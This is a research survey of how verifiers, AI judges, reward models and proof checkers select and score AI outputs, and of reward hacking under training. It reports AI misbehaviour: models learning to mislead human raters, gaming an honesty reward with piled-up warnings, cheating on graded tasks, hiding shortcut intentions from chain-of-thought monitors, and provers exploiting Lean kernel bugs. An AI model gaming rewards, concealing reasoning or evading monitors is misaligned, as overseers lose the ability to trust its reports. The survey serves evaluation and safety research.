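To create a shared mistake, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, added one misleading sentence to the description of a coding problem and left the hidden tests unchanged. Models wrote 64 programs from this description, and a model wrote tests from the same description to choose among them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the share of problems with a correct final choice fell from 86% to 72%. The share in which the pool contained a correct program but the tests selected a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. This second share rose in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4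 to 8.4 percentage points.

The misleading sentence affected the tests as well as the programs. The share of tests with inputs that contradicted the sentence fell by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 18.9 for the 32-billion one. When He and colleagues removed the sentence from the verifier's prompt but kept the same programs, wrong selections became less common. This is good evidence that the verifier caused part of the loss, and it suggests giving the verifier as little as possible of the material that might have misled the generator.

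### Errors of more recent judges

Newer judges have high average accuracy on mathematical proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested models on 292 machine-written proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of the proofs correctly, close to the human baseline of 90.4%. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) also reports from the same corpus that ranking eight proofs with OpenAI's o4-mini and selecting the top-ranked one raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 47%.

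A verifier's high accuracy can be worthless for selecting a proof when every candidate is wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes 48 proofs that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 judged about 85% of them correctly but accepted the other seven, even though it is considerably stronger than GPT-OSS.

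The most recent figures come from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), in which models judged patches from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the incorrect patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash 65.7% and GPT-5 mini 66.0%. The rates varied widely between agents, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

All three judges accepted incorrect patches far more often on issues that few other agents had solved, with a difference of 38 to 48 percentage points between an issue that none had solved and one that all had solved. These errors also do the most harm on hard issues, where correct patches are rare. Even if GPT-6 Sol accepted every correct patch and wrongly accepted others at its median rate on every issue, only 38% of the patches it accepted would be correct on an issue where a fifth of attempts succeed, compared with 91% where four fifths succeed. Within the same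 issue, incorrect patches from stronger agents were also more likely to be accepted, which extends Iyengar's finding about fixed tests to current judges.

A verifier that accepts many wrong answers can still be useful for best-of-N selection, because selection depends on how it ranks the answers. A verifier that rejects many correct answers can also be useful. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-flash judged attempts to turn word problems into optimisation problems. It wrongly flagged 35.6% of the correct attempts, but selecting by its judgements still gave the best results of any method tested, with 43.9% correct on one benchmark compared with 39.3% for majority voting.

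### How much of the possible gain verifiers achieve

Recovery, the gain over random choice as a share of the largest possible gain, allows a rough comparison between studies. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected the software project and wrote a list of criteria, and GPT-5 marked each patch against them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The table compares these results with the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B results on HumanEval+, using single-sample accuracy as the chance level. The recovery figures are calculated from the other columns.

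| Study and generator | N | Random choice | Verifier's choice | Best possible | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Rubrics*, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| *Agentic Rubrics*, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| He and colleagues, ordinary description | 64 | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 31% |
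| He and colleagues, misleading description | 64 | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 18% |

The rows differ in too many ways to rank the verifiers, but they show that a system can score well on a benchmark even when its selection is weak. Choosing among three models' patches resolved 78.2% of the 500 issues, while always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's patch would have resolved 76.8%, or seven fewer issues.

The type of evidence also matters. In the *Agentic Rubrics* experiment, tests that a model wrote for each patch gave a recovery of 38% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 63% for the written criteria. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a still better result from a model that simulates running the project's tests. Its selections stayed close to the best possible result as the number of patches grew.

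With the same candidates, a better judge can make a large difference. Landesberg had five models choose among four chat answers on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Recovery was 69% for GPT-5.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-4.1-mini, 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. Five judges are too few to establish how recovery depends on general ability. On the full set of prompts, recovery for GPT-5 was 21%, surprisingly far below the figure for its close successor, GPT-5.2.

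The choice of candidates can matter as much as the choice of judge. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison raised GPT-5's recovery to 67%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the serious answers apart. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, all four answers came from the same model, as they usually do in best-of-N. Recovery was only 2%, even though the judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores. A benchmark should therefore draw its candidates from the same generator whose answers the judge will score in use.

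*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking the one sound piece of work out of a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with one alternative at a time. Some loss is unavoidable. If a judge had an independent 90% chance of ranking the sound work above each alternative, it would rank it above all of five alternatives only 59% of the time.

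### Whether more samples keep helping

Some verifiers still improve results at the largest number of samples tested. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two open-weight judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, selected answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. The reference standard was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as one of the judges, so some of the gain may reflect preferences those two models share.

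More often, most of the benefit comes from the early samples. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median curve came within about three percentage points of its highest value by N = 10. Whether to pay for more samples therefore often depends on differences of a few points, which are expensive to establish.

Anyone who picks the best N after looking at the whole curve needs an error band that holds at every point at once. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, 6,400 answers give an unbiased estimate of the curve up to N = 64, but a standard method needs 192,000 to guarantee the whole curve to within about three points with 95% confidence. Many of those answers are needed because of differences between questions, which account for about three quarters of the variance at N = 64. Sarkar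 and Baichoo removed this source of error by returning to every question in each round, and obtained the same guarantee with 79,133 answers.

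## Training against a verifier, and refreshing it with new ground truth

Best-of-N chooses among answers that the generator already gives, which limits how often a rare flaw can be submitted. The verifier can pick an answer only if it appears among the N candidates, so an answer with probability q per attempt can make up at most a share Nq of submissions. A flaw that appears once in a million answers therefore reaches at most 0.01% of submissions at N = 100. Training has no such limit, because each time a flawed answer scores well, it becomes more likely to appear in later batches and be rewarded again.

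The theory of training with a KL penalty describes where this leads. If r(y) is the reward for output y and β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal trained model satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Training thus multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A type of wrong output becomes more common whenever its average factor exceeds the average for all outputs, even if it scores lower than correct outputs.

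*CriticHack* tests this on a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on scores from Robometer, a model that rates camera images of each attempt, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

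Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time. It had looked accurate because the figure across all failures was 85%, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little. If training doubled the weight of both successes and wrong-drawer failures relative to everything else, successes would rise from 17% to 26% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%, both at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

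Evaluators can apply this rule before any training by sorting the untrained system's failures into types and checking which types score higher than the outputs they would replace. In a block-stacking task, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead Robometer to reward stacking the wrong object. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement but did not raise it in the other two. The check cannot detect failures that the untrained system never produces.

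### Four reward signals for the same model

Reddy and Karmakar trained the open-weight language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did four runs of 400 steps, which differed only in the reward.

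In the first run, the reward model was a linear formula that predicted test results from surface features of the code and its syntax. The researchers fitted it once, to 1,600 programs from the untrained model, and froze it. In the next two runs, they refitted the same kind of reward model every 25 steps, using 10% of the latest programs. The labels for these programs came from a language model judge in one run and from the unit tests in the other. In the fourth run, the test results were the reward. The researchers also ran the tests on every program in the first three runs, but only to measure the outcome.

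| Reward | Final proxy score | Final executed reward | Peak executed reward | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 | 0.552 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.241 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 | 0.131 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0 |

The proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615 with the frozen reward model, while the answers shrank to degenerate fragments of about 17 tokens. When the reward model was refit on test results, the answers stayed at about 44 tokens and the trained model stayed much closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.096 instead of 1.35. The run with refits kept 86% of the fourth run's executed reward and used about a tenth as many test results during training.

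The judge's labels were wrong by 0.321 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which probably explains why they helped less than test results. But the results come from one random seed, one small model and one easy benchmark, and they cover the last 25 training steps, not new problems. Even the run rewarded with test results ended 0.23 below its peak. Using test results instead of judge labels gained only 0.11, about half that drop, so another seed might shrink or reverse the gain. Refitting on test results beat a frozen reward model by 0.33, which is harder to attribute to instability, especially as the frozen run ended up producing nonsense.

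### The alarm that failed

Each refit also provides a measure of drift, which could serve as a warning. Drift is the average absolute difference between the reward model's scores and the test results on the newly tested programs. Reddy and Karmakar predicted in advance that drift would rise and fall with the hacking gap, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5, but the correlation was 0.06. With only 15 refits, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.55, so drift may still be useful, but this result doesn't support relying on it.

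Drift can also mislead because it counts underrated programs as well as overrated ones, so it can be large when the hacking gap is zero. It can also rise as results improve. In a separate experiment on human-written MBPP solutions, refitting raised the average test score of the selected programs from 0 to 0.153. Drift rose too, because selection had moved to better programs whose scores were harder to predict. A benchmark that tracks training should report the signed gap alongside drift.

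### How refitting works

The synthetic programming tasks described earlier are the clearest example of the procedure. In each round, the researchers drew 512 new programs and scored them with the verifier. They ran the 32 highest-scoring programs, added the results to the verifier's training data and refitted the verifier to all the data.

The method works because programs the verifier overrates rise to the top of its ranking, where they are tested. If it overrates programs that square a number twice in a row, for example, many of them will reach the top 32, the tests will show that most of them fail, and the refitted verifier will score such programs lower. The next round does the same for whatever it overrates next. Over ten rounds, the true score of the top selection rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with refitting and fell to 0.125 without it. After twelve rounds of the larger replication, the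 weak verifier's selections scored 0.312 with refitting and 0.180 without it, and the strong verifier's scored 0.358 with refitting and 0.272 without it.

A search that adapts to the verifier is a harder test. Reddy and Karmakar first used a hill climber that tried 16 small changes to a program at each step and moved to the one with the highest score. Against a frozen verifier, it got stuck within about 15 steps on a program that the verifier scored too highly, and its true score averaged 0.178. When they stopped every 25 steps to run 25 of the programs it had visited and refit the verifier, it reached 0.297. The same search reached 0.869 when it was guided by the actual test results.

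The replication ran three searches against each verifier for 300 steps: a hill climber, an evolutionary search, and a search that detected each refit and moved to programs unlike those already tested. The hacking gap was between 0.26 and 0.28 with a frozen verifier and at most about 0.04 with refitting. Even the search designed to evade refits could not keep its scores inflated, and its final programs were better, at 0.279 compared with 0.206.

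One result initially went against refitting. The hill climber's final programs scored 0.207 with refits and 0.211 without. This happened because the climber compared new candidates with the score its current program had received before the refit. No candidate could beat that score, so the climber kept the same program. When the researchers rescored the current program after each refit, the result rose to 0.282. Any system that stores scores, such as a leaderboard or an archive of evolved programs, has to recalculate them whenever its verifier changes.

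Refitting a verifier corrects the weights it gives its features but does not give it new abilities. The linear model cannot represent what its features leave out, however many labels it is fitted to. In the replication, searches guided by test results reached between 0.59 and 0.68, about twice as high as those guided by a refitted verifier.

### Which outputs to label

Short programs are easy to label by running tests, but a reference label can also require an afternoon of an expert's time or a laboratory experiment, and then it matters a great deal which outputs are labelled. In the synthetic tasks, 300 labels on the programs the verifier ranked highest improved its Snd@N curve more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. With 3,000 labels each, the area under the curve was 0.664 for the top-ranked programs and 0.579 for the random ones.

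A common alternative is to label the cases on which several versions of the verifier disagree most. This scored 0.587, hardly better than random. Selecting by disagreement finds cases where the verifier is uncertain, so it tends to miss the confident errors that best-of-N exploits.

The advantage disappeared on real code. With 720 labels each, the area was 0.147 for the verifier's choices and 0.170 for random programs. Reddy and Karmakar first suspected that this verifier was too weak to choose informative programs, but in the synthetic tasks, labelling the top choices had helped even a verifier that started with only 150 labels. They then suspected that the labelled programs lacked variety, but an equal mix of chosen and random programs scored 0.148, no better than the verifier's choices alone.

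Their remaining explanation, which they have not tested, is that one verifier had to cover every MBPP problem, while each synthetic task had its own. Labels from the top of the MBPP verifier's ranking may correct its scores there but distort the ranking elsewhere. Until someone settles this, a team with an expensive reference standard would do well to compare the two labelling methods on a small budget first.

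Refitting also helps only when there is room for improvement. In an experiment with a Claude model as judge, the frozen judge already picked a perfect program on 34 of 40 problems, and refitting brought no measurable gain.

### Why better calibration can leave selection unchanged

A quick way to use new labels is to correct the verifier's scores on average. If the correction keeps the candidates in the same order, best-of-N still picks the same one. The correction can also make the worst overratings larger. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to ten programs, of which nine are correct and one fails every test. Changing the score to 0.9 cuts the average error from 0.42 to 0.18, but the judge now overrates the failing program by 0.9 instead of 0.6. This is why the largest overratings grew in the recalibration experiment described earlier.

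Training uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, so recalibration can change how fast a model learns and how it trades off reward against the KL penalty. But recalibration does not change which answer scores highest, so with enough optimisation pressure the model still moves towards answers that exploit the same flaw.

A correction can separate the failing program from the other nine only if it uses information that the score does not contain. Reddy and Karmakar built one from the judge's score and features of the code. The average error on the programs it selected fell from 0.352 to 0.146, but its rankings on new problems were not measurably better. The features made the corrected scores more accurate but did not capture the differences that determine which program is best.

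### People as the verifier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings, usually through a reward model that predicts them. This can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with evaluators who had three to ten minutes per answer. After training, the models were no better at answering questions about long passages or at programming, but they were better at convincing the evaluators, so approval ratings alone would have shown improvement. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

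Those models are old and the time limits were tight, so the figures are weak evidence about careful experts judging current systems. Later work has focused on the mechanism. According to *CriticHack*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) used the exponential formula above to explain how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and confirmed the predicted direction of the effect under best-of-N selection. Training makes agreeable answers more common even if raters score them only slightly above average.

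Rewards for good conduct can have the same problem. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish news report, says that in February 2026, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model had learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because these raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. That spring it froze changes to its environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Some of the people checking the verifiers had dismissed alerts about real faults as false alarms.

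Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on some of its worst training environments to see what the model would learn. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that the model readily cheated on other graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused harmful requests from ordinary users. It could be led to comply with such requests when the prompt mentioned grading and the environment contained a visible grader. Tests of what a model has learned from a faulty verifier should therefore include tasks with a visible grader as well as ordinary conversations.

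### Repeated rounds of reward-model training

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new ratings of the current model's answers, training a new reward model on them and optimising again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this process, mostly with eight random seeds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each round, this larger model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a much smaller reward model to those comparisons and trained a language model with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps.

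Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods, the gains slowed after the third round. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design tested. Keeping all the earlier comparisons in the training data worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.

Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, though it limited how far optimisation could go. Runs from other starting points, such as the previous round's model, often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The generator may keep a bad habit even after a better verifier stops rewarding it. This favours frequent refits, which catch the problem early, although nobody has yet compared refit schedules directly. Wolf and colleagues' simulated raters never tire or fall for a new style of argument, so the experiment can't show how well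 the process works with people.

New comparisons cost money, and some methods try to do without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the generator's internal activations as input and updates the reward model at every training step. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But each update treats the answer that the reward model already scores highest as the better one. The activations may help the reward model adapt as the generator's style changes, but if that answer is wrong, the update will reinforce the mistake, which only an outside label can correct.

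### When the soundness check becomes the target

Many developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it has taken a shortcut. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this can work. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning may reveal things the model would lose reward for showing in its answer, such as an intention to cheat.

That changes if the reasoning itself affects the reward. In March 2025, OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of an unreleased model as it solved coding tasks. Penalising the model for its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions while it kept cheating, according to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*.

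Google published more detailed figures in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon and set out its approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It had analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

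If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled, while the number acknowledged fell by only about 10%. A monitor that searched for the usual terms would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less likely to acknowledge its shortcuts, although it comes from a single pair of small runs.

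Developers should keep some measures of soundness out of the reward and check that they have stayed out, which is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought also casts doubt on later evaluations, since reasoning that looks innocent may no longer be informative. If developers then use that model's reasoning to begin training its successors, the successors may inherit the habit of concealment.

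Google's stated policy, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid using its monitors' output as a training signal. Google does use what the monitors find to repair its training environments. Removing a loophole this way takes away the reward for the shortcut without hiding the evidence, as penalising the model for mentioning the shortcut would. Even repairs apply some optimisation pressure if a team keeps retraining until the monitor stops flagging problems. Picking the run with the fewest flags out of ten is best-of-10 selection with whole models as the candidates. That pressure is far weaker than thousands of training updates, but the team should record how many runs it tried.

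Another approach is to train models to admit their shortcuts. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe models that learned to follow misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, when the hints predicted the reward. Ordinary models usually invented a justification for the hinted answer. Models first trained to acknowledge hints almost always did so, even with kinds of hint left out of that training. They still took the shortcuts, and because the admission is a trained behaviour, any later reward that penalises admissions could remove it.

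Refreshing a verifier requires the same separation. In the four-run experiment, MBPP's unit tests supplied both the labels for refitting and the final measure of success, so the experiment did not measure any gaps in those tests. A benchmark that refits its verifier should therefore hold back a separate set of tests whose results are never used to refit the verifier, adjust the reward or choose between runs.

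## Where the reference standard comes from

A soundness score compares a verifier with a reference standard, so mistakes in the reference become mistakes in the score. Reference judgements come mainly from formal proof checkers, hidden tests, later events and experts. Proof checkers are the most reliable of these but cover the fewest questions. Experts can judge almost anything, though they often disagree.

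### Proof checkers and misformalised problems

Lean's kernel, the part of the system that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. It can check even proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

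Writing the formal proof takes the most effort. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as building it. AI has greatly reduced this effort. It formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned as a five-year project.

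The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with some duplication. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of the defect. Half of the certified defects were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver can "prove" a problem stated as an axiom by citing it.

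Other defects change a problem's meaning. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 equals 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can mean something different. An early version of one problem in the CombiBench benchmark assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. Zero is a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never be true, and any conclusion followed from it.

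These defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found competition problems whose formal statements gave away the answer that the informal versions asked contestants to find.

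Automated review can find possible errors but cannot replace human reviewers. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in the collection. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating an informal statement that was accurate and explicit. In other cases, the informal problem was incomplete. For example, Paul Erdős asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values free of certain powers, and attempts to formalise the question showed that it needed several extra conditions.

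More than a third of the collection consists of supporting statements, mostly simple facts that test whether a definition behaves as intended. The maintainers also run AI provers on both the statements and their negations. When a prover succeeds, inspection usually reveals a misformalisation. Even so, an audit of one frozen set of 100 problems found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were unprovable and three were too weak. The maintainers never alter a released set, because later scores could then not be compared with earlier ones, so they put corrections into the next version.

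It also helps if someone other than the solver writes the statement in advance. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of a solution to the Hopf problem used statements already in the collection. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also used a statement from the collection, with only technical changes. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians still dispute whether that proof answers the original question, although Lean and several independent checkers accept it. The statement covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, and no proof checker can determine whether that is enough.

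### Bugs in the checker

Provers have also exploited faults in Lean itself. In versions before 4.20.0, one search command could report success without giving the kernel a complete proof to check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes what may be another case from the same model. The proof compiled and looked like an ordinary induction, but its difficult step relied on the faulty command. The researchers exposed the problem by listing the axioms the proof depended on.

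Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, since a model could also find the bug by trying commands at random. Either way, a benchmark would have counted the proofs as correct.

A fault in the kernel is more serious. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that allows a kernel-certified proof of the proposition False, from which any other statement follows. People using AI found several such bugs in 2026. In July, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

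A more dangerous bug came to light within days. According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar exploited a fault in the kernel to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. The exploit worked even through comparator (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

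In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness issues found by AI adversarial testing. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) attributes the reports to OpenAI. An OpenAI agent had used one of the issues to produce two different proofs of False.

Checking proofs with several independently written kernels is still the best defence, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Kumar's example shows that this protects better against accidents than against a search that targets all the kernels. Benchmark organisers should therefore use patched versions, check which axioms each proof depends on, run more than one kernel and recheck old proofs when someone finds a new bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend banning a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and marking unsolved problems so that later proofs cannot cite them as established.

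*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that a formal proof of a program's safety is also limited by its mathematical model of how the program runs, which may differ from the real machine.

### Hidden tests

Running a program shows how it behaves, but only on the inputs someone chose. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which Stroebl and colleagues used as reference standards, reduce this weakness by adding many hidden tests to HumanEval and MBPP.

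If the same tests are used to select a program and to score it, every accepted program counts as correct, so the measured success rate is the chance that at least one attempt passes. In the earlier example of a hard problem, that chance is 99.9% after 100 attempts, while the true success rate is 27%.

Imperfect hidden tests reveal only part of this error. If they accept a fifth of the wrong programs that pass the visible tests, the measured success rate in the same example is 41%. Stroebl and colleagues treat programs that pass the extended tests as correct and note that the true gaps are larger if this assumption fails. Hidden tests can also reject correct programs, as some in SWE-bench Verified do, which makes a verifier look worse than it is.

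Passing hidden tests also doesn't show that a program has qualities the tests don't measure. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were also worse at following instructions about naming, comments and line length. A system selected only on test results might become harder to maintain without any change in its score.

The organisers also have to protect the machinery that runs the tests. Reddy and Karmakar point out that a system could attack the sandbox or tamper with whatever is being measured. They suggest randomising the environment and re-running a random share of the results. None of the exploits they found in their experiments attacked this machinery, but they expect more capable systems to try.

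### Forecasts and other claims settled later

For claims about the world, the reference can be, as in RSR-Bench, an event that happens after the organisers freeze the benchmark, so the outcome can't leak in advance.

The frozen set of 100 open problems in *Formal Conjectures* works in a similar way. None of them had a formal proof when the set was frozen, so every system started at 0%. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three had already been solved in the literature. Building such a benchmark therefore includes checking that each problem is still open.

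The main drawback is delay. To avoid it, Reddy and Karmakar suggest giving systems only material from before some past date and scoring their answers against what happened afterwards. This supplies millions of outcomes immediately, but the model's training data must also end before that date, or the model may reproduce outcomes from that data.

One proper scoring rule for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports r, the expected score is

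q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = q.

The Brier score also separates calibration from the ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones. Group the claims by forecast, and then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and the share of its claims that came true. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall share, b. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the claims. In the table, forecasters A, B and C judge the same 100 claims, of which 50 come true, while D chooses 100 easier ones.

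| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for 50 claims (40 come true), 20% for the rest (10 come true) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | Same groups as B, but 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| D | 99% for every claim (99 come true) | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

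A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell true claims from false ones. C sorts them as well as B does but is overconfident. D has no resolution, yet its Brier score is by far the best because its claims are so easy that almost any forecaster would do well on them. Giving every system the same questions prevents this difference in difficulty.

Training on settled outcomes doesn't necessarily make forecasts vaguer. Reddy and Karmakar repeatedly refitted a simple model that predicted whether short programs would pass at least two of eight tests. Over twelve rounds, calibration error fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039 and resolution rose from 0.051 to 0.101. However, the model didn't choose its own claims, so the experiment did not test D's strategy.

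A system that can act in the world can also improve its score by making its forecasts come true. Reddy and Karmakar consider this an open safety problem and argue that only outcomes the system hasn't influenced should count.

### Expert judgement and the TASTE benchmark

Some questions can't be stated formally, tested or checked against a convenient future event, and the usual substitute is expert opinion. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tried to build a reliable reference from expert opinion for deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a task on which experts often disagree.

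Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of which came from real proposals for a research fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal a score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

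| Agreement with the other pair | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Agreement rose from 53%, close to chance, to 68% only for confident judgements made after discussion. Discussion alone didn't help. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points, and the improvement over the 59% for confident judgements before discussion could be due to chance. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that any benefit came from the conversation and not from pooling opinions.

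For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which a researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points. They included pairs of proposals written for different questions and allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. They call this expert accuracy, but it measures agreement between experts. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to 59%.

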